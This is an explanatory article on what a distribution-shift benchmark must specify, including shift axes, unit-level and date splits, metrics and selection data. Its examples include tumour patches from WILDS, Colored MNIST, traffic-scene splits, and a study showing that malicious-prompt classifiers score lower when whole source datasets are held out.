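# What a distribution-shift benchmark must specify: shift axis, splits, metrics and adaptation limits

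## What a distribution-shift benchmark is and what its score claims

A distribution-shift benchmark is a standard test of how well a machine-learning model works on data that differ from its training data. Like other benchmarks, it consists of a dataset, a rule that divides the dataset into training and test parts, and a way of scoring predictions. Most machine-learning benchmarks divide the data at random, so the training and test examples come from the same distribution, meaning the same probability law over inputs and correct answers (labels). A model that does well on the test part should then do about as well on further data of the same kind. In practice, models are often used on data of another kind. For example, a hospital may run software that a company developed on other hospitals' scans, or an ecologist may run a species classifier on photographs from a newly placed camera. Any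 such difference between the training and test distributions is a distribution shift, and the designers of a distribution-shift benchmark deliberately build one into the split.

### A tumour detector at a new hospital

Pathologists look for cancer in thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain and scan into images. Stains and scanners vary, so slides from two hospitals can look different even when the tissue is alike. The *WILDS* benchmark (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes this problem as one of its ten datasets, which cover shifts that arise in real applications, such as those between hospitals, cameras, countries and years. It specifies a split and a metric for each dataset and has a public leaderboard for competing methods.

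The tumour dataset holds about 450,000 image patches from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model must tell whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the data for choosing settings, and the fifth supplies the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for testing because its patches looked most unlike the others. Half the patches in each split have tumour tissue at the centre, so guessing scores 50%. Networks with standard training averaged 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

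A random split of the training hospitals' patches would have produced only the first of these numbers, which correctly measures how well the detector will do on more patches from the same slides. Someone who wants to install the detector at a new hospital needs to know how well it will do on that hospital's slides. The competition from which the dataset derives had slides from all five hospitals in both its training and test sets, so its results were little help with that either.

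A random split can also reward a model for recognising where an image came from instead of detecting disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The jointly trained network reached 0.931 on new images from both systems together, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. The pooled score is higher because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. A ranking that ignores the X-rays and places every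 Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient already reaches 0.861. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital was correct on more than 99.9% of images from these two systems. When they resampled the training data to create a tenfold difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals, the score on pooled data rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

The same happens with tumour slides. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to predict clinical and genetic features from slides in a large American cancer archive. They first put slides from each hospital in both the training and test sets, then kept each hospital's slides in only one of the two. Of 56 features that looked predictable in the first setup, accuracy fell for 51 in the second, and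 for 20 of them the networks no longer did detectably better than chance.

Much larger models have not removed the problem. Pathology foundation models are networks pretrained on large numbers of slides so that others can build small classifiers on their output. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten of them. In nine of the ten, images that the model represented as similar were more likely to share a medical centre than a cancer type. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a lung-cancer task, classifiers built on one such model averaged 82.7% at the hospital that supplied their training data and 78.8% at other hospitals. A random split would not reveal this gap because, as *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) points out, random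 division destroys the structure that would expose the error.

### Domains, weights and the kinds of shift

Koh and colleagues describe all such cases with one piece of notation. A domain $d$ is a set of examples that share a recorded source or condition, here a hospital, and $P_d$ is the distribution of examples within it. Training and test data are two mixtures of the same list of domains:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

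Each weight $q_d$ is the share of domain $d$, and each set of weights sums to 1. The distributions $P_d$ stay fixed, so only the weights change between training and test. For the tumour detector, the training weights are positive for three hospitals and zero for the other two, while the test weights are $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$.

In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from the training data. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but in different proportions. For example, one WILDS dataset contains online comments, some of which mention a particular religion or ethnic group, and a toxicity classifier has to work for comments about each group, including groups that are rarely mentioned. Some problems combine both types of shift. The satellite-image dataset in WILDS has training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards, so the years are new,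 but the same five world regions appear in both sets.

Average accuracy on the test mixture is the weighted sum of the accuracies in each domain, so it can change substantially even if the model doesn't. Koh and colleagues report accuracies of 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa on the satellite task. If a test set contained only these two regions, the model would score 0.9 × 55.3 + 0.1 × 32.8 = 53.1% with 90% American images, and 35.1% with 90% African images.

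The notation does not constrain $P_d$ for a domain with zero training weight, so a model can succeed there only if the new domain resembles the old ones in some respect that training can pick up. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) stress in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that every method for this setting rests on an assumption of this kind, which nobody can test in advance.

Three more terms recur throughout. In-distribution (ID) data come from $P^{\text{train}}$, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution, in a benchmark usually $P^{\text{test}}$. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training: given $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss function $\ell$ that penalises wrong predictions, it looks for the model $f$ that minimises the average loss

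$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

with no regard to which domain an example comes from. It is the standard baseline for methods that do use the domains. To compare such methods on equal terms, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, software that initially ran nine training algorithms on seven image datasets under three rules for choosing the final model. They built it because earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and selection rules, and under equal conditions ERM proved hard to beat.

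### Colored MNIST

Real hospitals differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model has relied on. A small artificial dataset avoids this. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) made one by colouring MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Each image first gets a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. This label then flips with 25% probability to give the final label. Images with final label 1 are coloured red and those with label 0 green, but the colours are swapped for 10% of images in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

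Digit shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time everywhere, since even a perfect reader of digits is wrong wherever the label flipped. Colour predicts it 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, and later papers such as *Fishr* (2021) name the domains after these figures. Colour here is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in training but not reliably elsewhere. The accuracies of two idealised models, with a coin toss for comparison, follow directly:

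| Model | 90% domain | 80% domain | Training average | Test domain (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On a random split of the training domains, the colour model wins by 10 points. In the test domain it loses by 65.

A model that can use both cues has the same problem. When shape and colour disagree in the pooled training data, colour is right more often, so the most accurate rule is to follow colour every time, which again gives 85% accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues found that networks trained with ERM come close to this rule, scoring 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. The 2.4 points above 85% most likely come from memorising individual training images. On greyscale copies of the images, the same kind of network scored 73.5% and 73.0% respectively.

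### From the score to the commitments

A score on a distribution-shift benchmark describes how well a particular method, given particular information, performs under a particular change. The score has a definite meaning only if the benchmark's designer has specified each of these parts.

Specifying "this change" takes two decisions, which *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit for models that predict how road users will move. One function assigns each traffic scene a value for a characteristic, such as the number of bystanders irrelevant to the car's decision. A second function selects which values to hold out, in this case those of the 15% of scenes with the most bystanders. Choosing the characteristic fixes the shift axis, the recorded attribute along which training and test data differ, and choosing the held-out values fixes the splits.

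Colored MNIST shows how much the choice of held-out domain can matter when the shift axis stays the same. If the 80% domain is held out, colour agrees with the label in (90 + 10) / 2 = 50% of the training images, so it is useless and the best rule is to read the digit. If the 90% domain is held out, colour agrees in 45% of training images, and shape is again the better cue. Ordinary training therefore does badly on only one of the three possible splits, the one that holds out the 10% domain. DomainBed holds out each domain in turn and averages the results, for which the idealised figures predict (75 + 75 + 10) / 3 = 53.3% for ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured 52.0% when they chose models using data from the training domains. The 17.1% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported is also for ERM, on nominally the same dataset.

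The choice of split can change how methods compare, as well as their scores. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (Gupta, 2026) sorts purchase records into product categories. Because organisations buy the same things repeatedly, about 60% of the test records under a random split repeated a text from the training data. On one of two collections, the random split showed no clear difference between a fine-tuned language model and a simple look-up of the most similar record, but the language model led by 2.3 to 3.6 points under three stricter splits. *Ampe-DB* (2026), a dataset of recordings of a Ghanaian game, comes with three splits and a warning not to treat their results as estimates of the same quantity.

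"Given this information" covers more than the training set. It also includes the data used to choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and decide when to stop training, as well as any unlabelled examples from the test domain. On the lung-cancer task, Vardi and colleagues report that their method gained 6.0 points with unlabelled images from the target hospital and 2.2 points without them. These gains are not directly comparable, because the first experiment used one training hospital and the second used four. A benchmark therefore has to specify the selection data and set adaptation limits, which state whether a model may adjust itself to unlabelled test inputs (test-time adaptation). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a similar list for its own field, where a claim of generalization extends only as far as the "declared shifts, data partitions, and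 target-access budgets".

Judging whether a model "does this well" requires a metric and a baseline. As the satellite example showed, an average depends on the mix of regions. The drop from ID to OOD accuracy can also mislead by itself. In Colored MNIST, neither the coin toss nor the shape model loses accuracy in the test domain. Navarro and colleagues likewise point out that weak predictors have little accuracy to lose. Even when accuracy does drop, the drop measures the effect of the shift only if the test data are about as hard as the training data. The tumour detector's accuracy fell by 22.9 points, but patches from the fifth hospital might simply be difficult. Koh and colleagues checked this by moving one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the loss came from unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides.

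### Accidental wins

An accidental win is a higher score that comes from an unstated benchmark choice and not from the property the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose two teams each train the same pair of networks on Colored MNIST, one relying on colour and the other on shape. The first team selects its final network using held-out images from the training domains, where the colour network scores 85% and the shape network 75%. It therefore picks the colour network, which scores 10% on the test. The second team selects using a few labelled images from the test domain, picks the shape network and scores 75%. If the second team credits the 65-point difference to its training algorithm, it is reporting an accidental win, because both teams had the same networks to choose from. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds would not reveal the problem, because the advantage would recur each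 time. If the second team had stated how it chose its network, its 75% would support a narrower claim about what is possible with labelled test-domain data.

Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, tested whether a language model's estimates of how strongly each variable matters can improve simple statistical models on a new population. For yes-or-no outcomes they looked at the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its "yes" predictions that are correct. F1 requires a cut-off, usually 0.5, above which a predicted probability counts as a "yes". They found that using this fixed cut-off substantially overstates the gains whenever the shift changes the proportion of true cases. If true cases are more common in the new population, a method that merely raises all probabilities will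 find more of them and can gain F1, though it ranks patients no better than before. The baseline could have gained the same benefit from a lower cut-off. The probabilities themselves did become reliably more accurate, but this is a smaller result than the F1 scores had suggested.

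## The shift axis: which recorded attribute separates training from test data

A shift axis can be a single recorded attribute or a combination of several. For the tumour detector, it is the hospital. In Colored MNIST, it is the combination of colour and label. Every domain has about as many red images as green ones, and only the pairing of colours with labels changes between domains. A designer can split data only by attributes that were recorded. Without notes on how each laboratory stained its slides, the designer cannot split by stain, even if staining differences cause the model's errors.

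Shifts along the same axis can differ in size and in statistical type, so the name of the axis does not specify either one. As an example of size, if colour matches the label in 90% of training images, it could match in 80% or 10% of test images. The statistical type is the part of the relation between inputs and labels that changes.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution, with inputs $x$ and labels $y$. The probability of an input and a label occurring together factors in two ways:

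$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

In its pure form, each of the three standard types changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x) \neq q(x)$ | $p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x)$ | A new camera takes more photographs at night, but a zebra is still a zebra |
| Label shift | $p(y) \neq q(y)$ | $p(x \mid y) = q(x \mid y)$ | Pneumonia is rarer at the new hospital but looks the same on an X-ray |
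| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x) \neq q(y \mid x)$ | $p(x) = q(x)$ | Doctors change the definition of a diagnosis |

Authors do not always keep to these definitions. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which presents 15 prediction tasks, acknowledges in a footnote that it uses such terms more loosely.

The types of shift also overlap more than they appear to in the table, because a pure label shift can change $p(y \mid x)$ as well. Suppose a sign on an X-ray appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without, at both hospitals. A patient with the sign then has an 81% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, but only 9% at the NIH rate of 1.2%.

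Colored MNIST fits none of the three. Between the 90% training domain and the test domain, the share of images in which shape and colour indicate the same label falls from 70% to 30%, so $p(x)$ changes. Among those images, the indicated label is correct 96% of the time in training and 25% in the test, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes too. The definitions of the digits stay the same, but the link between the label and colour, which should not matter, changes.

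### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, built a classification around such features. They separate the features that determine a label from those that do not, such as the colour of an aeroplane. Let $z$ be a value of a feature of the second kind. Diversity shift comes from the set $\mathcal{S}$ of values that occur only in training or only in the test, such as a background that no training photograph has. Correlation shift comes from the set $\mathcal{T}$ of values that occur in both but go with different labels:

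$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1. If half the test photographs show snow and no training photograph does, while all other backgrounds occur in both sets, diversity shift is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. If the two sets share no backgrounds, it is 1. Colour in Colored MNIST is an example of correlation shift. Each colour covers half of both sets, so the square-root term is 0.5. Given the colour, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.8 between the sets, so correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8. The square-root term gives little weight to values that are rare in either set.

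Both measures are zero if a feature's values occur in both the training and test sets in different proportions but keep the same relationship to the label. They can therefore fail to detect a subpopulation shift that changes only the mix of domains. *Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) calls diversity shift a generalisation of covariate shift, but these formulas give zero for a covariate shift that only reweights inputs already seen in training.

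Ye and colleagues estimate a photograph's irrelevant features because no list of them exists. They train a network to predict whether an example comes from the training or the test set, given its input and label. The network must learn whatever differs between the sets, which it represents as eight numbers per example. They then use a smoothing method to estimate how densely each set fills this eight-dimensional space. Regions where one set is practically absent count towards diversity shift, and the rest count towards correlation shift. The procedure samples all classes equally often, so by design it does not measure label shift.

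On Colored MNIST with a 90% training domain, the estimated correlation shift fell as expected, from 0.67 for a 10% test domain through 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18 to 0.00 as the test domain approached 90%. The 0.67 is below the 0.8 computed above, probably because the network's eight numbers also encode digit shape. The formula gives 0.65 when applied to shape and colour together.

| Dataset | What separates training from test data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
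|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| PACS | Photo, art, cartoon or sketch | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product image or photo | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Tumour patches | Hospital | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Pairing of colour and label | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | Pairing of gender and hair colour | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
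| NICO | Pairing of background and object | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A new collection of similar photos | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

Most datasets lie close to one axis of this plane. Surprisingly, ImageNet-V2 shows nearly as much correlation shift as Colored MNIST, although its photographs look practically the same to people as those of the original ImageNet. The tumour estimate is of little use because it exceeds the theoretical maximum and its error is almost as large as the estimate itself. Estimates also depend on the choice of network, and a larger one gave 2.68 for one PACS split. The size of a shift does not measure its difficulty, as Ye and colleagues stress. ERM scored 94.7% on their version of the tumour task, using a network pretrained on everyday photographs, but 63.3% on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes and a far smaller estimated shift.

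The type of shift may still determine which method looks best. Ye and colleagues compared 15 algorithms with ERM. An algorithm gained a point for each dataset where it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and lost a point for each where it trailed by more than that. No algorithm scored above zero on both the four diversity datasets and the three correlation datasets. RSC, which switches off the features a network relies on most, scored +2 on the diversity datasets and −1 on the correlation datasets. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst training domain, scored −1 and +1 respectively.

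This evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. Group DRO's +1 comes entirely from Colored MNIST, since it only matched ERM on CelebA and NICO. The two groups of datasets also differ in more than the type of shift, because Ye and colleagues used labelled test-domain data to select models only for Colored MNIST and CelebA. However, a small extra experiment on ImageNet-V2 is consistent with the main result. RSC, SagNet and CORAL, which had equalled or beaten ERM on the diversity datasets, scored 28.3%, 31.0% and 31.9% on ImageNet-V2, compared with 32.4% for ERM.

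### Axes that carry other changes with them

When the test data come from a new hospital, the stains, scanners and patients all change. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that stains account for most of the variation, but a split by hospital cannot confirm this because it does not separate the three. They did fix the proportion of tumour patches at half in every split, which makes the result easier to interpret but the test less realistic, because that proportion would also change at a real hospital.

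Their wheat dataset, in which a model has to find wheat heads in overhead photographs, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It is split by country, with European fields in the training data and North American fields among the test data. Crop variety, lighting, growing conditions and planting density all change along with the country, and crowded wheat heads are harder to tell apart in any country.

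The satellite task from WILDS shows that naming a single shift axis can mislead, because its designers split the images by year but score the model by its worst region. On new locations photographed in the training years, Koh and colleagues measured 69.1% accuracy for Africa, second only to Oceania among five regions. On images from 2016 onwards, accuracy for Africa was 32.3%, while the other regions lost between 2.8 and 10.8 points. Africa's low score therefore comes from the combination of region and year. Comparing regions within the training years would have missed it, and averaging over regions would have hidden most of the drop.

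The cause of the later loss of accuracy on African images remains uncertain. A new satellite sensor came into use in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping sharply at that point. Koh and colleagues suspect that part of the loss comes from Africa's different mix of buildings, with more single homes and fewer recreational facilities. But this difference cannot by itself explain a loss that appears only in later years, unless Africa's own mix changed. Scarce data is not a sufficient explanation either, because Oceania has even fewer training images and accuracy there held up much better.

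In PACS, a set of 9,991 images of seven kinds of object, the shift axis is the style of depiction. The four domains are photos, art, cartoons and sketches, and researchers usually hold out each in turn and average the results. Style has no natural scale. Moving from photos to sketches removes colour and most texture, while moving from photos to paintings may remove neither. The average therefore combines different kinds of shift, and few real applications involve any of them.

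Designers also have to decide how finely to divide an axis. If domains are too coarse, average accuracy can hide failures within them. The comment dataset in WILDS merges Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other identities into "other religions", so that each group has at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments. A classifier that was right on 90% of the comments about four fifths of such a group and 40% of the rest would still score 80% on the whole group. Domains can also be too fine. The molecule dataset in WILDS divides 437,929 molecules into 120,084 domains, each a family of similar structures. This leaves fewer than four molecules per domain on average, too few to measure accuracy reliably in a single domain.

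Defining domains too narrowly can also make a test too easy. In the wheat data, a domain is one imaging session, at one place and time with one sensor. Holding out single sessions could leave another session from the same country in the training set, so the benchmark holds out whole countries.

### ControlledShifts: one dataset, three axes

Navarro and colleagues address part of this problem by making the axis replaceable. Their benchmark uses one function to describe each traffic scene (the characterization function) and another to withhold part of the range (the splitting function), so anyone can test a different axis by replacing only the first. All scenes come from one collection of driving data, so their format and recording quality stay constant.

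Three benchmarks draw on about 45,000 scenes, and each uses about 15% of scenes as its test set, with a random split for comparison. BackgroundAgents splits scenes by their irrelevant bystanders, using human annotators' judgements of which road users matter. EgoSafeShift ranks scenes by a score for how much danger the car must anticipate. Environments turns each road map into a graph, groups similar graphs and holds out the groups most clearly separated from the others.

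Four transformer networks and a simple reference model that uses only the car's own past movement were trained on each benchmark. The table gives the average change from seen to unseen scenes. Position error is the distance between the car's true final position and the closest of six predictions.

| Split | Scenes held out | Change in position error | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | A random sample | +0.6% | −0.2% |
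| BackgroundAgents | Most irrelevant road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | Highest danger score | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | Most distinct road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The random split shows almost no change, so re-splitting by attribute creates real shifts. Which axis is hardest depends on the metric. The split with the largest rise in position error also has the largest fall in collisions.

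Navarro and colleagues combine five error measures into two scores. Quality compares a model with the simple reference model, and stability compares it with its own results on the random split. The two scores rank the models in nearly opposite order. Wayformer, one of the transformers, had the best quality, while the reference model was the most stable even though its position errors were more than twice as large on every split.

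Defining a shift with an explicit function does not guarantee that the split isolates that shift. In BackgroundAgents, the designers delete the irrelevant road users from the held-out scenes before testing, so models train on intact scenes and are tested on altered ones. Without results on the intact versions of the held-out scenes, nobody can tell how much of the 21.1% comes from the deletion. Environments holds out simpler roads, mostly long straight stretches, and the reference model's position error fell by 4.6% on them.

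Most pairs of benchmarks share 8% or 9% of their combined test scenes, about what two random 15% samples would share, but BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift share only 1%. An overlap so far below chance means that the two characteristics are linked, although Navarro and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that the benchmarks test separate conditions. By chance, 15% of the BackgroundAgents test scenes would also be in EgoSafeShift's danger set, but only about 2% are. Scenes full of irrelevant traffic are rarely the dangerous ones, which may partly explain why collisions fell.

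### Synthetic and natural axes

Some researchers avoid having several attributes change together by creating the shift themselves, for instance by recolouring digits or blurring photographs. *GSCLIP* (2022), a paper on explaining shifts between datasets, notes that such transformations are clearly defined but do not represent natural shifts, while datasets of real shifts tend to be small or to lack systematic records of what differs.

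Synthetic axes isolate a cause. If only the colour changed, colour explains the drop in performance, and the experimenter can control the size of the change. Koh and colleagues accept this, and mention that training with artificial blur has improved accuracy on photographs that really were blurry. But they object that such successes often don't transfer to other shifts or datasets. They cite models that withstand artificial image corruption but not a change of dataset, and a method that helped on a standard image dataset but consistently did harm on satellite images.

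The results of Ye and colleagues support the objection. On Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed for invariant risk minimization (IRM), IRM scored 60.2% and ERM scored 29.9%. On CelebA, a set of real face photographs, IRM scored 85.4% and ERM scored 87.2%, and on NICO the difference was within the error. A gain on a synthetic axis is good evidence about the mechanism that axis isolates, but only data from places such as hospitals or satellite archives can show whether the mechanism matters there.

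Re-splitting real data, as in CelebA and NICO, is a middle course between natural and artificial shifts. For NICO, Ye and colleagues set the proportions of real photographs with each background. One training domain has 400 animals on grass and 10 on snow, while the test set has 10 on grass and 90 on snow.

Dimitriadis and colleagues go further and let an algorithm choose what to hold out. In 40 tabular datasets, they used an evolutionary search to find and remove connected regions in the middle of the data where trained models did badly. A model built from smooth curves lost less accuracy in the held-out regions than LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees (p = 0.006). This result concerns how well models predict within a gap surrounded by training data. The gap does not correspond to a hospital, year or other recorded attribute, and because the search selects regions where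 particular models fail, the choice of those models can affect the comparison.

### Real shifts that caused no drop

Natural shifts often barely reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset to WILDS only if standard training lost substantial accuracy under the shift, and also reported on candidates that did not qualify. Models trained to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written up to 2013 were at most 1.1 points less accurate on later reviews than models trained on those later reviews. The largest such gap for Yelp reviews was 3.1 points. Models trained to list the kinds of object in New York street scenes scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California. Models trained on a mixture of day and night scenes did slightly better on night scenes alone than on the mixture.

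The task matters here as much as the axis. Other researchers found that models do get worse at drawing boxes around objects in night images from the same driving dataset, and Koh and colleagues remark that noticing tail lights is easier than outlining the car.

One excluded dataset had large gaps between groups that the shift did not cause. It records stops by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the model predicts whether the person had one. When the threshold was set so that the model found 60% of all weapons, its positive predictions were correct 36.2% of the time for white pedestrians and 13.5% of the time for Black pedestrians. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians gave 13.1% for that group, so a lack of suitable training data did not explain the gap. Models did lose accuracy on new cell types in a genomics dataset, but Koh and colleagues left it out because training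 was unstable and the cell types differed greatly in difficulty.

Selecting datasets with performance drops is reasonable for a benchmark meant to stimulate new methods, since a dataset on which ERM already does well leaves little to improve. But because all ten WILDS datasets were selected for showing a drop, they cannot be used to estimate how often real shifts do harm. The selection also puts ERM at a disadvantage, since it is known to struggle on these datasets. It is therefore more significant that the three alternatives Koh and colleagues tried generally failed to beat ERM, except on the online comments.

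A benchmark made up only of harmful shifts can hide a method's side effects. Suppose a method gains 3 points under harmful shifts and loses 2 under harmless ones. The benchmark would show only the 3-point gain. If four in five of the shifts a user meets are harmless, that user's score falls by 1 point on average (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1). Including a few harmless shifts as controls would reveal the loss.

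## Splits: what makes a test domain unseen

After the designer chooses a shift axis, the split assigns examples to the training side or the test side. A test domain is unseen only if nothing on the training side reveals it.

### The unit of separation

A random split assigns each example to training or test individually. A distribution-shift benchmark usually assigns a larger unit as a whole, such as all the images from one patient, photographs from one camera, files in one code repository or records in one dataset. This unit of separation has to stay on one side of the split because its examples share details that have nothing to do with the task.

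Suppose four wildlife cameras have each taken 100 photographs, each showing either a zebra or an impala. At cameras A and B, 90 of the photographs show zebras, and at C and D, 90 show impalas. One model identifies the camera from the background and predicts that camera's more common animal. Another classifies the animal itself and is right 80% of the time at any camera. If the designer assigns each photograph at random to the training or test set, both sets contain photographs from all four cameras, and the background model scores 90% to the other model's 80%.

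If the split holds out all of camera A, the background model has no training images of A's scenery. Suppose that it confuses A with each of the other three cameras with equal probability. Only B would lead it to predict "zebra", so its expected accuracy is (90 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 36.7%. The other model still scores 80%.

The first result is still useful to an ecologist who will keep the same four cameras in place, because the background model will do better there as long as the animals stay where they are. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that no single split is right and that the purpose of an evaluation should determine the choice.

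Units are often nested. A tissue patch belongs to a slide, the slide to a patient and the patient to a hospital, so holding out patients tests a model on new people at familiar hospitals. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026) shows how much the level at which data is split can matter. PROTACs are molecules that make a cell destroy a chosen protein, and the task is to predict which ones work. AUC was 0.902 under a random split and 0.897 when molecules with the same core structure were kept on the same side of the split, so a designer who separated only the molecules would have concluded that leakage was negligible. But AUC was 0.668 when all records for one target protein were held out, and 0.616 when a whole protein family was held out.

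Part of the fall comes from how the scores are combined. The random-split figure is a single score over all predictions, while the two lowest figures average a separate score for each held-out protein or family. As with pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH, a model can raise its pooled AUC by giving higher scores to cases from the source with more positives.

Sometimes a dataset doesn't record the unit. Proteins with a common ancestor resemble each other, for example, but the dataset may not list their families. *ReLaG* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs such groups from the data. Its software links pairs of samples that are closer than a chosen distance, looks for densely linked clusters and assigns each whole cluster to training or test. In a simulation with short proteins from 1,000 families, test scores under splits that kept related proteins together matched performance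 on newly generated data. The simulation follows the same assumptions as the method, so the match may be worse on real data. The user also has to choose the distance within which samples count as related. Lavertu and colleagues suggest setting it with unlabelled samples from the intended use, so that new clusters lie about as far from the training clusters as the training clusters lie from each other.

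The choice of split can decide which method looks better. *Refnd* (2026) compares a linear model with a small neural network at predicting how strongly short proteins act against microbes. Under a random split, the neural network led with a correlation of 0.664 against 0.599. When similar proteins were kept on the same side of the split, the linear model came out slightly ahead on average.

### Holding out each domain, one domain or the future

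Leave-one-domain-out testing uses every domain as a test in turn:

1. Set aside all examples from one domain.
2. Train on the other domains, without using the labels of the one set aside to choose settings.
3. Test the resulting model on the domain set aside.
4. Start again with the next domain, and average the scores at the end.

For $D$ domains, if $f_{-d}$ is the model trained without domain $d$ and $A_d$ is accuracy in that domain, the result is

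$$\frac{1}{D} \sum_{d=1}^{D} A_d(f_{-d})$$

PACS has four styles of image, and its average score comes from four networks, each trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The average measures how well a training procedure generalizes to an unseen style, not the accuracy of any single network. The four scores are not independent, because any two networks share two of their three training styles. Although each network is trained without one style, researchers see all four during a project and can adapt their method to them.

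With a fixed held-out domain, everyone uses the same training and test data, and the designer can pick a case that matters in practice. One training run is enough for a score, which helps when training takes a lot of compute. But the result applies only to that domain. In Colored MNIST, as the first section showed, ERM does badly on one of the three possible held-out domains and well on the other two.

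In a split by date, a model is trained on older data and tested on newer data. This reproduces the situation of someone deploying a model today and keeps later information out of training. The PROTAC study includes such a split, with publications from before 2023 for training and those from 2024 for testing. The satellite task in WILDS uses images from 2013 to 2015 for validation, so that there is a gap between the training and test periods.

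A date split does not isolate the effect of time. If the same patients, cameras or repositories appear before and after the cut, a model can score well by recognising them. If new ones appear after the cut, they may cause a low score, rather than the passage of time. The choice of date also matters, because laboratory work may be years older than the paper that reports it. A molecule published in 2024 may also be a close variant of one published in 2021. A single cut tests only one later period, so a model that does well on 2024 data may still fail on 2026 data. Repeating the test with several cut-off dates would show how much the result depends on the year.

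### Classifiers for malicious prompts

When a dataset is a collection of smaller datasets, the natural unit to split on is the whole source dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers that flag malicious prompts sent to language models. He assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two very similar datasets, leaving 17. The classifier applies logistic regression, a simple linear method, to a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

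Fomin first used standard five-fold cross-validation, which divides the prompts into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset therefore appears in both the training and test data. He then held out each dataset in turn. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, a gap of 8.4 points. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

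Six of the datasets came with official test sets, on which AUC was 0.997 because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data. But when Fomin held out the six datasets entirely, accuracy was between 1.2 and 25.4 points lower than on their official test sets.

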